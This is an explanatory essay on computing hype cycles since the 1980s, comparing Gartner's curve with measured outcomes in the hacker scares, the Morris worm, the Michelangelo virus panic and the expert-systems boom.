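# Hype Cycles in Computing Since the 1980s: What the Public and the Experts Expected, and What Happened

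## What a hype cycle is and how expectations can be compared

A hype cycle is a pattern in which people's expectations of a new technology rise far above what it can yet do, collapse when it disappoints, and partly recover as people learn what it is good for. The American consultancy Gartner has drawn this pattern as a curve every year since 1995, and the curve is now widely known in the computer industry. People also apply it outside computing, to fuel cells and management fashions.

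Hype has no agreed definition. One contributor to the website of 4S, a learned society for the study of science and technology, counts promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy and strong emotion among its ingredients. Comparing episodes requires a narrower definition, so here hype means any expectation, hopeful or fearful, that goes well beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. This definition does not depend on the outcome, so it includes wild claims that happened to come true and excludes forecasts that were carefully reasoned from the data but proved wrong.

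Computing has had many hype cycles since the early 1980s. Newspapers and legislators became alarmed about teenage hackers and, a few years later, computer viruses. Companies and governments put money into expert systems, programs that encoded the rules of thumb of human specialists. Investors in the late 1990s believed the Internet was growing faster than traffic data showed. Then came the Year 2000 problem (the fear that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century), Web 2.0 and its virtual worlds, cryptocurrencies, and the present wave of artificial intelligence. In most of these episodes somebody was collecting data, which often contradicted the headlines. With AI the gap is now reversed, and specialists expect more than the public does.

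### Gartner's curve

Gartner divides the life of a technology into five stages:

- Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or an early demonstration draws press coverage, though often nobody can yet buy a usable product.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: the publicity brings a few success stories and many failures. Some companies act, but many do not.
- Trough of Disillusionment: trials fail to deliver and interest wanes. Some producers go under, and the rest keep their funding only if they improve the product enough to satisfy the early customers.
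- Slope of Enlightenment: second- and third-generation products appear, more companies pay for pilot projects, and cautious ones still hold back.
- Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption starts to take off.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) uses Britain's railways as the classic example of a hype cycle. Nineteenth-century investors, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, invested heavily in railway shares, which then crashed. After the crash, the companies still built the lines with the capital they had raised.

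In 1992 Howard Fosdick argued in *Enterprise Systems Journal*, a small magazine for people who ran corporate computer departments, that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is of any use to them. David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, says the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph and his phrase "hype phase" for a 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Fenn gave a slightly different account in interviews with Pollock and Williams, who studied Gartner's analysts for their book *After Hype*. She said she had noticed a recurring pattern and taken inspiration for the names of the stages from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*. The phrase "hype cycle" was in circulation that year. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, quotes a computer industry analyst who told the *Daily News* in August 1995 that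 Netscape was going public in the middle of "an intense technology hype cycle".

Fosdick's graph had a separate line for how effective the technology actually was, and Fosdick warned that only technologies with a future would go on to grow. Gartner's graph has no such line, only a single curve that always recovers.

Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino explained in a 2008 book that the curve combines two others. The left side is a bell curve of enthusiasm and disappointment, and the right side is an S-curve of performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The height of the line therefore represents excitement at one end and something closer to usefulness at the other. According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" until 2009 and "expectations" afterwards. Vagueness about what the axis measures is one of Shi and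 Herniman's main complaints in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023). The older S-curve of adoption, which Everett Rogers made famous in 1962, plots something countable, the number of people who have adopted an innovation. But it offers little or nothing for the period before the first adopters appear, which is the period Gartner's customers ask about.

Raskino told The Irish Times that Gartner places a technology on the chart by looking at stock market activity, mentions in the media and enquiries from clients, and that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. One analyst described the final placement to Pollock and Williams as a "judgment call". Another said that up to 400 people might haggle over where the dots on one chart should go.

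Gartner also sells the chart as a product and reserves the full research for paying clients. Shi and Herniman put its customers at more than 10,000 companies, including most of the world's 500 largest. Its analysts sort clients into aggressive, moderate and conservative types and advise each on when to buy. One analyst recalled large American banks that set their innovation budgets partly by the charts. Sellers use the charts too. Broadcom, which owns the software company VMware, republished Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) in a newsletter for its own AI product. None of this makes the placements wrong, but Gartner has a commercial interest in the best-known tool for detecting hype.

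### Tests of the curve

Nobody can check the height of the line on Gartner's chart because the vertical axis has no unit. The order of the stages is easier to check, by following each technology through the charts for successive years and seeing whether it passes through every stage in order.

Academics have done surprisingly little of this. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) put Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009 in sequence. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence that hype cycles occur, and reported "incongruences" with what Gartner had published. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle models, while leaving open whether Gartner's curve is worth keeping.

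Michael Mullany of the venture capital firm Icon Ventures wrote the most widely read review, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after finding no retrospective of the charts. Asked how Gartner's predictions had held up, his firm answered, "Not that well." The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that it is now taken for granted. "Emergent computing" vanished. Speech recognition, which looked almost ready, took decades longer. Mullany found that few technologies on the charts since 2000 had passed through a recognisable cycle, and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones early on. A summary on the networking blog ipSpace, *Worth Reading* (2020), also notes that Gartner missed major technologies even as they became mainstream. Smartphones are the standard example. Gerard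 observes that they appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006 without ever having appeared at the Peak.

In August 2024 *The Economist* extended Mullany's work and estimated that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies went from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. By the magazine's account, cloud computing and solar power spread without a bust, while home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes went through a boom and bust and have yet to return in any meaningful way.

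If four in ten of the technologies in the trough climb out, and those survivors make up about a fifth of all technologies, then only about half of all technologies ever fell into the trough. The rest either caught on smoothly or faded without much of a crash. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that every technology that climbed out also reached wide use, but it suggests that the typical technology does not follow the full hype cycle curve.

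The data behind these estimates come largely from Gartner's own dots, and the analysts' working habits bias them in more than one direction. Pollock and Williams learned that Gartner now removes a technology after three years at most, to make room for new ones. A technology that drops off the chart while in the trough may therefore still be doing well, and a count that treated every disappearance as a failure would overstate the number of failures. Another habit favours the curve. Analysts told the two scholars that they never move a dot backwards, because doing so would admit a mistake. They have broken this rule at least once, with two AI entries in 2024, but as long as they mostly keep it, the stages will appear in the right order almost automatically. Because this habit favours the curve, a low completion rate in the data is fairly strong evidence against the curve as a general law.

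The early rise and fall has better support, some of it from people who did not use Gartner's charts. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype-cycle dynamics for all three technologies it covered. Other researchers have found similar patterns in media coverage, patents and searches. A peak followed by disappointment is therefore real and fairly common, but the recovery is unreliable. Supporters of failing projects still cite the curve as if it guaranteed a comeback, a habit Gerard complains about in cryptocurrency. On *The Economist*'s numbers, a technology in the trough has somewhat worse than even odds of recovering, and the curve can't be used to predict which ones will.

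Mullany argues that the hype cycle persuades so many people because memory is selective. People unconsciously remember their predictions as better than they were, and they remember the technologies that survived because they are surrounded by them. Evidence of what people expected of a technology should therefore come from what they said before the outcome was known.

### Who counts as an expert

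"The experts were wrong" and "the experts warned us" can both be true of the same episode, because "experts" covers people with different knowledge and aims. It helps to distinguish four groups. The public is everyone without specialist knowledge of the technology, including most journalists, investors and officials, however senior. Builders are the specialists who make the technology. Measurers are specialists who collect data on how it performs or spreads, whether or not they also build it. Promoters are people who gain money, votes or attention if others believe a claim. The claim can also be a frightening one, since a firm that sells protection benefits from fear.

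One person can fill several of these roles. Mullany, an investor in start-ups who had spent twenty years bringing to market the products of companies such as VMware and Netscape, is a promoter by trade. But Mullany acted as a measurer when reviewing two decades of charts, and reached a conclusion awkward for people who sell new technology. Gartner's analysts are measurers to the extent that they collect data on adoption, but they also depend on clients renewing their subscriptions. Several of them used to work in the fields they now cover, and one admitted to Pollock and Williams that people who study a technology tend to think it is further along than it is and move its dot too fast. Even Gerard, who has no charts to sell, asks readers for subscriptions and has a reputation as a critic to maintain.

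It is more useful to ask what each speaker had measured and stood to gain than to label the speaker an expert or a member of the public. A builder may know exactly how a system works but have no idea how many people use it. A fund manager who has read every report on an industry may still be a layperson about its technology.

### The certainty trough

How close people are to a technology affects how sure they are about it, but in an unexpected way. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1990) examined how American engineers and officials came to believe that nuclear missiles would land close to their targets. The missiles used inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments measured acceleration and a computer calculated the missile's position from those readings, without any outside signal. It was hard to know whether this would work in a war, because test missiles flew over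 the Pacific, while the real ones would have crossed the Arctic along untested paths.

The people who produced the missile accuracy figures remained doubtful about them, because they had handled the test data, made the corrections themselves and knew which assumptions the result depended on. People far removed from the programme, or committed to a rival such as the manned bomber, were also doubtful, but because they distrusted the institution making the claims. The most confident were the officers, managers and officials in between, who believed in the missile and relied on its accuracy. They received the figures without the caveats, and their loyalty to the programme gave them no reason to look for them.

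The certainty trough is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. Uncertainty starts high, falls, and then rises again as distance increases. Gartner's trough is unrelated and marks a low point of enthusiasm. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) contrasts this pattern with the common expectation that those closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it, and calls that expectation an oversimplification.

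MacKenzie offered the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, without a scale for working out how certain a given person ought to be. It describes certainty rather than optimism, since a person can be quite sure that a technology will fail. The curve helps explain how people can spread exaggerated claims without lying. A promoter who repeats a startling figure with complete conviction may have heard it from a colleague who heard it from an engineer, with a qualification lost at each step. A journalist looking for a confident authority is likely to find one in the trough, because the people with the data will keep qualifying their answers.

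### Setting a claim against its outcome

All this suggests what a fair comparison needs. For each episode, from the hacker scare to present-day AI, the same information has to come together:

- The claim, with its number if it had one. "The Internet will change everything" cannot fail. A stated growth rate can.
- The date on which someone made it, and the date by which it was supposed to come true. Whoever bought into speech recognition in 1995 was right about the direction and wrong by decades about the timing, and for an investor that is simply wrong.
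- The source, and what that source stood to gain. An interest does not refute a claim, but it is a reason to look for figures from someone without one.
- What specialists said at the time, preferably those who were measuring. Opinions they formed afterwards do not count, for the reasons of memory that Mullany gave.
- The measured outcome, and who measured it.

Studies of forecasting accuracy similarly need forecasts with a date and a checkable result. The outcome is sometimes the hardest part to establish, because people who hear a warning may act on it. If nothing then goes wrong, the danger may never have existed, or their actions may have removed it. Optimistic forecasts can also be hard to judge, because a promise of growth can attract the money that produces some of that growth.

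Sometimes, though, the comparison is easy, as with the Michelangelo virus, which was due to strike in March 1992. Journalists reported beforehand that it could affect as many as five million computers. The best-known source of that figure sold antivirus software, and researchers who tracked infections expected far fewer. Estimates made afterwards were in the tens of thousands at most.

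## Hackers and computer viruses, 1983 to 1992

Public fear of hackers dates roughly from the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983. In it, a teenager with a home computer and a modem (a device that connects computers over the telephone) goes looking for unreleased video games, reaches a military computer instead and nearly starts a nuclear war. The break-in was less far-fetched than the war. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had warned about the security of networked military computers since the 1960s. Kaplan also writes that President Reagan, after seeing the film, asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

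That summer the FBI traced a series of intrusions to some young men in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after the local area code. They had entered about 60 computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and one at the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York. They did little damage. At Sloan-Kettering they deleted billing records, which cost the hospital about $1,500. But the case resembled the film, and one of the group, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* and then before a House subcommittee, which watched a clip from *WarGames* at the same hearing.

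Until October 1984, no federal law dealt specifically with breaking into a computer, and two of the 414s pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. The House committee report on the 1984 bill cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do over a telephone line. The act passed that October covered only classified information, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added fraud, damage to other people's data and trade in passwords. Nobody had good figures for how much harm outsiders were doing. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International, who had collected cases of computer crime since the early 1970s, thought dishonest employees were a much greater danger than teenagers with modems. His view was consistent with Vessey's, since a system can be easy for outsiders to break into even if most of the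 thieves are employees.

### The Morris worm and the E911 document

The best-known test of the 1986 act was the case of Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. On 2 November 1988 Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, and it multiplied so fast that it brought many machines to a halt. Newspapers reported that it had infected 6,000 computers, a figure still repeated. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later explained that someone had guessed that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

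The well-known figure of 6,000 infected machines is a tenth of 60,000, a common estimate of the size of the network. Both numbers were guesses, and the tenth was the weaker one. Hayes (1990), in the magazine *UnixWorld*, put the number of disabled machines at up to 3,000 and the cost of lost time at up to $10 million. *Fighting Computer Viruses*, a 1997 *Scientific American* article by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues at IBM, mentioned only "hundreds of computers". The published figures differ by a factor of about ten, though the sources may not all have counted the same thing, since a machine can carry a worm without breaking down. The worm did cause real disruption, and by Hayes's account it took days of work to clear from the network. A jury convicted Morris early in 1990.

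Prosecutors also relied too heavily on one figure in the E911 case. In 1990 they charged Craig Neidorf, a University of Missouri student, with fraud after his electronic newsletter, *Phrack*, printed part of a document that another hacker had copied from a computer at the telephone company BellSouth. The document described the administration of E911, the enhanced American emergency number, and BellSouth valued it at $79,449. Bruce Sterling reconstructed the sum in *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992) and found that it included the full price of the $31,000 workstation on which an employee had written the document, a $6,000 printer and $22,000 worth of publishing software, all of which BellSouth still had.

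At the trial in July the defence showed that Bellcore, a research company owned jointly by the regional telephone companies, sold much the same information by mail order for $13. The prosecutors' figure had been about 6,000 times as high, and they dropped the case within days. The same month Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, launched the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend civil liberties on computer networks. A run of police raids on suspected hackers that year had convinced them that such a group was needed.

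### Five million computers

A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to something else and travels with it. Around 1990, viruses usually spread on floppy disks passed between personal computers. The Michelangelo virus, which appeared in Australia and New Zealand early in 1991, spread this way. It overwrote part of the hard disk whenever someone started an infected PC on 6 March. According to *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (Cluley, 2012), the Australian programmer Roger Riordan chose the name after a friend born on 6 March mentioned sharing a birthday with the artist. Cluley, who was writing antivirus software for a British company at the time of the outbreak, suspects that a duller name would have caused a smaller scare.

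The story broke in late January 1992, when the manufacturer Leading Edge admitted shipping about 500 PCs with the virus on their disks. The software company Da Vinci Systems had sent out some 900 infected disks, and Intel later stopped shipping a product after finding the virus in 839 packages. These real and embarrassing failures gave reporters a reason to ask how many computers had the virus. Most of the answers they got are in *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day timeline that a virus specialist compiled from the newswires within two weeks of the event. The table adds two answers from other accounts.

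| 1992 | Who | Estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | John McAfee | 5 million PCs worldwide | Sold antivirus software |
| 17 February | David Stang | 1 in 1,000 PCs at a large company has any virus at all | Research director, National Computer Security Association |
| 21 February | Tori Case | Up to 5 million worldwide, 500,000 of them in the US | Product manager at a McAfee competitor |
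| 2 March | John McAfee | "Over a million" | As above |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein | 25% of PCs in the US, 30% in Britain, 15% in Germany | Professor, University of Hamburg |
| 4 March | USA Research | 64,390 PCs in the US | Market research firm |

*'Michelangelo' Scare Stirs Fears About Computer Viruses* (Burgess, 1992), a *Washington Post* report that also carried Stang's estimate, put the number of IBM-compatible PCs in the world at about 60 million. McAfee's estimate of five million was one in twelve of these. Brunnstein's 25% came to about 15 million in the United States alone, three times McAfee's worldwide total. The newswires carried both of these estimates, the two most alarming, although they could not both have been right.

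For *The Little Virus That Didn't*, an article in the *American Journalism Review*, Smith asked McAfee where the figure of five million came from. He said it rested on a study in which 15% of the computers at 600 sites had the virus. That rate applies worldwide only if the 600 sites were typical, and sites that an antivirus company hears about are likely to have viruses. McAfee also said that he had given reporters a range: "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". If so, the press used the top figure. By 2 March the Associated Press was reporting that the virus lay dormant in an estimated five million machines, with no lower figure, and television newsreaders repeated the sentence the next day. Qualifications are lost in this way as claims reach people in MacKenzie's certainty trough. Ted Koppel, introducing a *Nightline* programme on the subject, did admit to "a wealth of ignorance".

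McAfee had an obvious interest in the scare, as did Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant who kept calling reporters after the Leading Edge story. Tibor admitted to Burgess that he was partly hoping to find clients, and he found one. McAfee told Smith that he never contacted a reporter and that the scare cost his firm money, because it trusted users to pay for its programs and had to take calls from people who never had. That may be true of the first weeks, but in October the company raised $42 million by selling shares to the public, and Cluley thinks the publicity helped.

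Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the high estimates. Brunnstein's was the most extreme, yet his laboratory was giving its detection program away, and it got 28 mailbags of requests after he announced the program on German radio and television. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1992) wrote in its March issue that the virus appeared to be widespread. Its correspondent had just watched Cuban specialists check disks at a computer fair in Havana, where 27 of the 75 infections they found were Michelangelo, and concluded that 6 March would be a day of reckoning worldwide. People who examine infected disks all day see many viruses, but they don't see the machines that nobody has asked them to check.

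Some vendors played down the threat. Peter Tippett, whose company Certus also sold antivirus software, told the Associated Press that a computer user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to catch Michelangelo. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at Stang's association, says he told reporters early on to expect no more than 10,000 infected machines worldwide. Burgess had been sceptical in print since 17 February, and Smith credits *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* with similar restraint. They had reason to be careful, because another virus scare, in October 1989, had come to little. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that none of several thousand PC users at the University of California's Irvine campus had seen a sign of that virus.

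### 6 March and after

The day passed quietly. AT&T reported that the virus had erased data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. If one PC in twelve had carried the virus and nobody had removed it, the company would have lost data on about 20,000. Boston University had three cases among 2,000 computers, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012). The largest reported cluster was in South Africa, where the director of a virus helpline in Johannesburg counted about 1,350 affected machines. USA Today's news digest, *Decisionline* (1992), published that figure on 9 March, along with one expert's count of about 2,000 reports of damage worldwide.

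McAfee now estimated that at least 10,000 computers had been hit. He told Smith that he had counted the calls he received from victims and guessed that they were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls. Even the smaller reports were unreliable. For a while the newswires included 2,400 victims at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, but only 400 computers there had any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo. Cluley's firm took a few dozen reports and could not be sure that the virus was responsible for all of them, because everyone with a broken PC was blaming Michelangelo that morning. A total between 2,000 and 10,000 seems fair, so the five million was too high by a factor of at least 500 as a forecast of damage. These figures don't show whether it was equally wrong about infections.

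### How IBM counted infections

A group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State began measuring virus infections in about 1990. The group followed a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, where employees used antivirus software and reported what it found to a central office. For each incident, the office recorded the date, the place, the virus, and the number of PCs and floppy disks infected (White, Kephart and Chess, *Computer Viruses*, 1995).

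*How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, a conference paper by Kephart and White from March 1992, counted incidents and infected machines separately. An incident began when a virus entered an organisation from outside and ended when every machine it had reached was clean. The average incident in 1991 involved only 1.6 PCs, so viruses were hardly spreading inside these companies. If the companies' defences stayed about as leaky as before, the number of incidents would rise and fall with the number of infected machines outside. By counting incidents, IBM could therefore follow the trend in infections worldwide using a few hundred thousand of its customers' PCs.

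In the last three months of 1991, about one PC in 1,000 in this population caught a virus from outside. Stoned and Jerusalem, the two most common viruses, together made up about a third of the incidents.

Press reports gave the public an exaggerated picture of how common viruses were. The research firm Dataquest had surveyed about 600 large organisations and found that 63% had encountered a virus on at least one computer. *The New York Times* reported this as 63 percent of 600,000 personal computer users. Kephart and White estimated that such mistakes made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was. They also showed that a survey of large organisations would find viruses at nearly all of them even if few PCs were infected. At the infection rate they calculated from Dataquest's 1990 data, 0.42 incidents a year per 1,000 PCs, an organisation with 100 PCs had a 4% chance of encountering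 a virus that year, and one with 10,000 PCs had a 98.5% chance.

White and his colleagues say they forecast from their data that about as many PCs would lose their disks to ordinary hardware failure on 6 March as to Michelangelo. Their account of the forecast dates from 1995, when the outcome was known, but the counts behind it were in the March 1992 paper, and rough arithmetic supports it. If between 3% and 10% of hard disks failed each year (an assumption, though not an extreme one), then 5,000 to 16,000 of the world's 60 million PCs would lose a disk on any given day. The reports of Michelangelo damage fall in or just below that range.

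IBM also sold antivirus software, so its researchers had as much to gain from a panic as McAfee did, but they published figures that suggested a panic was unwarranted.

### Why viruses level off

The IBM group also wanted to know why viruses were so rare, and borrowed a model from the study of infectious disease. In this model, the birth rate, β, is how often an infected PC passes the virus to another machine, and the death rate, δ, is how often somebody discovers and cleans an infected PC. In the simplest version, every PC is equally likely to exchange disks with every other.

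Let *i* be the fraction of PCs that have the virus. New infections appear at the rate β*i*(1 − *i*), because passing the virus to a PC that already has it adds nothing. Cures happen at the rate δ*i*. The virus stops growing when the two are equal, and solving for *i* gives the plateau:

*i* = 1 − δ/β

If, on average, each infected PC in a group of 100 passes on a copy of the virus every 10 days (β = 0.1 per day) and its owner takes 50 days to notice and remove it (δ = 0.02 per day), infections at first outpace cures by five to one. Once 80 PCs are infected, they pass on 8 copies a day, but four out of five reach a PC that already has the virus. That leaves 1.6 new infections a day, which equals the number of PCs that owners clean (80 × 0.02 = 1.6), so the number infected stays at 80. The formula gives the same share, 1 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.8.

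If the owners notice after nine days instead, the death rate rises to about 0.11, which is higher than the birth rate, and the virus dies out after infecting a few machines at most. The epidemic threshold is the point where the two rates are equal. White and his colleagues simulated a network of 100 machines on either side of it. Infections reached a plateau when the birth rate was higher, and the virus died out when it was lower.

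According to the model, most known viruses never turned up in a real incident because their death rate was higher than their birth rate. The model also shows what was wrong with the most alarming forecasts. Tippett had argued in 1991 that every virus would multiply exponentially until about 20% of computers had it. Kephart and White tested this sort of reasoning on their own data. An exponential curve closely fitted the first three quarters of 1990, with incidents doubling every 4.7 months, and it predicted a ninefold increase by the end of 1991. The actual increase was two-and-a-half-fold. When they fitted the 1991 figures, the doubling time had stretched to 12 months, and they expected it to be longer still in 1992.

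But the simple model also fails, as the IBM group acknowledged. In the formula, a virus settles at one PC in 1,000 only if β exceeds δ by just 0.1%. One virus might happen to fall that close to the threshold, but it would be a strange coincidence if a whole collection did. Kephart and colleagues blamed the assumption that everybody swaps disks with everybody. People share software with a few friends and colleagues, who mostly share with each other, so a virus soon runs out of new machines to reach. Simulations with this kind of clustering produced the slow, roughly linear growth seen in the data. They also lowered the plateau, though not by enough. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) suggested that numbers were also low in well-run companies because staff who find one infected PC check its neighbours.

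So IBM's researchers could measure how common viruses were better than they could explain it. For judging Michelangelo the measurement was enough.

### Did the scare prevent the damage?

As soon as the day was over, people who had raised the alarm argued that it had worked. McAfee told the Associated Press on 6 March that damage was low partly because so many users had taken precautions. John Schneidawind, who covered the story for *USA Today*, told Smith that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage. This is a small example of the preparedness paradox, and it is unusually testable because IBM was counting infections while people were taking precautions.

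Many people did take precautions. In some places they queued around the block for antivirus software, and the US computer emergency centre, CERT/CC (1992), had advised every site to check its machines before 6 March. In the two weeks before that date, virus reports from the computers IBM monitored rose to the highest level the group had recorded. White and his colleagues attributed the rise to more people checking their machines, since the viruses had already been there. People found Stoned, which did no deliberate damage, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

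The paper gives no total for Michelangelo, but the scale on its graph stops at 0.4 incidents per 1,000 PCs in two weeks. Even Stoned cannot have exceeded that, so Michelangelo, at a third of Stoned's rate, came to roughly 0.13 per 1,000 at most. McAfee's figure of five million implied 83 infected PCs per 1,000. If we allow for more than one PC per incident, and assume that the average PC was ten times as likely to have the virus as those of IBM's careful customers, the result is still about a fortieth of McAfee's figure. If millions of PCs had been infected, two weeks of searching would have found them, and it did not.

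Still, the scare did prevent some damage. The IBM group notes that in a population like theirs, the same infections would probably have been discovered within weeks anyway. That is true of Stoned, but discovering Michelangelo in mid-March would have been too late. The best estimate of how many machines were at risk probably comes from a USA Research survey of 5,000 computer installations, which USA Today published the day before the trigger date. It reported Michelangelo on 1.5 of every 1,000 workplace PCs. If home PCs were no worse, that rate implies 90,000 infected machines among the 60 million worldwide. If 2,000 to 10,000 of them lost their data, the publicity and the fact that some machines stayed off that day may have saved most of the tens of thousands of owners who were really in danger. No evidence supports the claim that the coverage saved millions.

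Later years could show how much damage Michelangelo would do without the publicity. In a March 1992 exchange on the mailing list VIRUS-L (van Wyk, 1992, *VIRUS-L Digest V5 #75*), Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher in Hamburg, predicted that people would ignore the warnings in 1993 and lose many more disks. Ken De Cruyenaere, a security coordinator at the University of Manitoba, doubted it, because the virus had either been found already or been noticed when it wiped a disk. Neither 1993 nor 1994 was much of a test, since 6 March fell on a weekend in both years, when most office PCs were off. In 1995 it fell on a Monday, and that September White and his colleagues still described Michelangelo as a virus that was never very prevalent.

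The cost of the scare is harder to measure. Rutstein, who had called it overhyped, also told one of McAfee's employees that the hype was justified if it saved one critical machine at a hospital. The IBM group thought that people had spent vast sums of money and time on a threat much smaller than they had been led to believe. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) noted that many antivirus companies had record sales before 6 March, but that the public had distrusted the industry's figures ever since.

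That distrust could have been dangerous, because the next wave of viruses did spread faster. White and his colleagues correctly warned in 1995 that networks might carry viruses around the world faster than people could respond. But their forecast dealt with viruses that infect programs and the start-up sectors of disks. Within months, a virus called Concept was spreading through Microsoft Word documents, which people exchanged far more often than programs. By 1997 it was the most common virus in the world.

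## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1980 to 1993

Artificial intelligence (AI) went through a boom in the same years as the virus scares. The specialists who had data on viruses mostly asked for calm, but AI specialists made some of the largest claims about their field.

The boom rested on expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to one case at a time. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, finds a rule whose conditions match the facts of the case, applies it, adds the result to the facts, and repeats this until no rule applies.

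Suppose a computer manufacturer wants a program that completes customers' orders, and begins with three rules:

- Rule 1: If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
- Rule 2: If a controller has no place yet and some cabinet has two free slots, put the controller there.
- Rule 3: If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has two free slots, add a cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and a processor in a cabinet with one free slot. Only Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller needs two slots, so Rule 3 applies and the engine adds a second cabinet. Rule 2 then applies, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet, which completes the order. The programmer never wrote the sequence of steps. In principle, anyone could improve such a program by adding a rule, which was a large part of its appeal.

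Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, did most to popularise the idea. In 1965 his group began DENDRAL, which worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from chemical data. MYCIN, which the Stanford researchers finished in 1980, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. As the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains, MYCIN kept its rules separate from its inference engine, so its makers could remove the medical rules and use the engine for other subjects. Software companies sold such engines without rules as "shells", and "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists to write the rules for them.

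### XCON

Businesses took notice of expert systems because of one program at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a Massachusetts computer manufacturer. A typical order for DEC's VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, and customers often left out something essential or chose incompatible parts. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand. According to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC employee Polit, the editors could not keep up, and many attempts to automate their work had failed.

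John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University succeeded with a program he called R1 and DEC called XCON. According to *R1* (McDermott, 1980), he spent five or six days learning the basics, read two manuals, and wrote a first version with fewer than 200 configuration rules. For the next four months, DEC's experts pointed out mistakes in its output, and he corrected the rule responsible or split it in two. By June 1980 the program had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration, and descriptions of 420 components.

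In late 1979 DEC had tested the program on 50 orders. Six experts spent an hour or two on each result and found 12 errors in the program's knowledge. After McDermott's team fixed these, it configured all 50 correctly.

The task suited the method because, at nearly every step, the rules contained enough information to exclude wrong moves, so the program rarely had to go back and try something else. In much expert work, such as deciding whom to lend money to, rules cannot exclude wrong moves as reliably.

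Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. DEC later claimed savings of more than $40 million from XCON and a related system together, a figure the historian Thomas Haigh cites in his 2024 *Communications of the ACM* column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. DEC had a reason to advertise the savings because it also wanted to sell machines for AI work, but its years of using XCON are good evidence that the program was worth having.

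XCON was weak evidence about expert systems in general. Time noted that for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology.

### Japan's project and the American response

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute in Tokyo to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had differed in their electronics, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, but the fifth was meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once, and to let people talk to it in ordinary language. American accounts put the planned budget at up to $850 million over ten years. The Japanese government eventually spent roughly 55 billion yen, or between $300 million and $400 million at the exchange rates of the period.

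Feigenbaum, who also co-founded three companies, and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a threat in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that Japan might overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Haigh describes the campaign as hugely successful. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes, Alvey and ESPRIT.

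DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out the plan for the American military programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in *Strategic Computing* (1983). The stated goal was to provide the country with "a broad line of machine intelligence technology" and to demonstrate it on three military problems: a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle.

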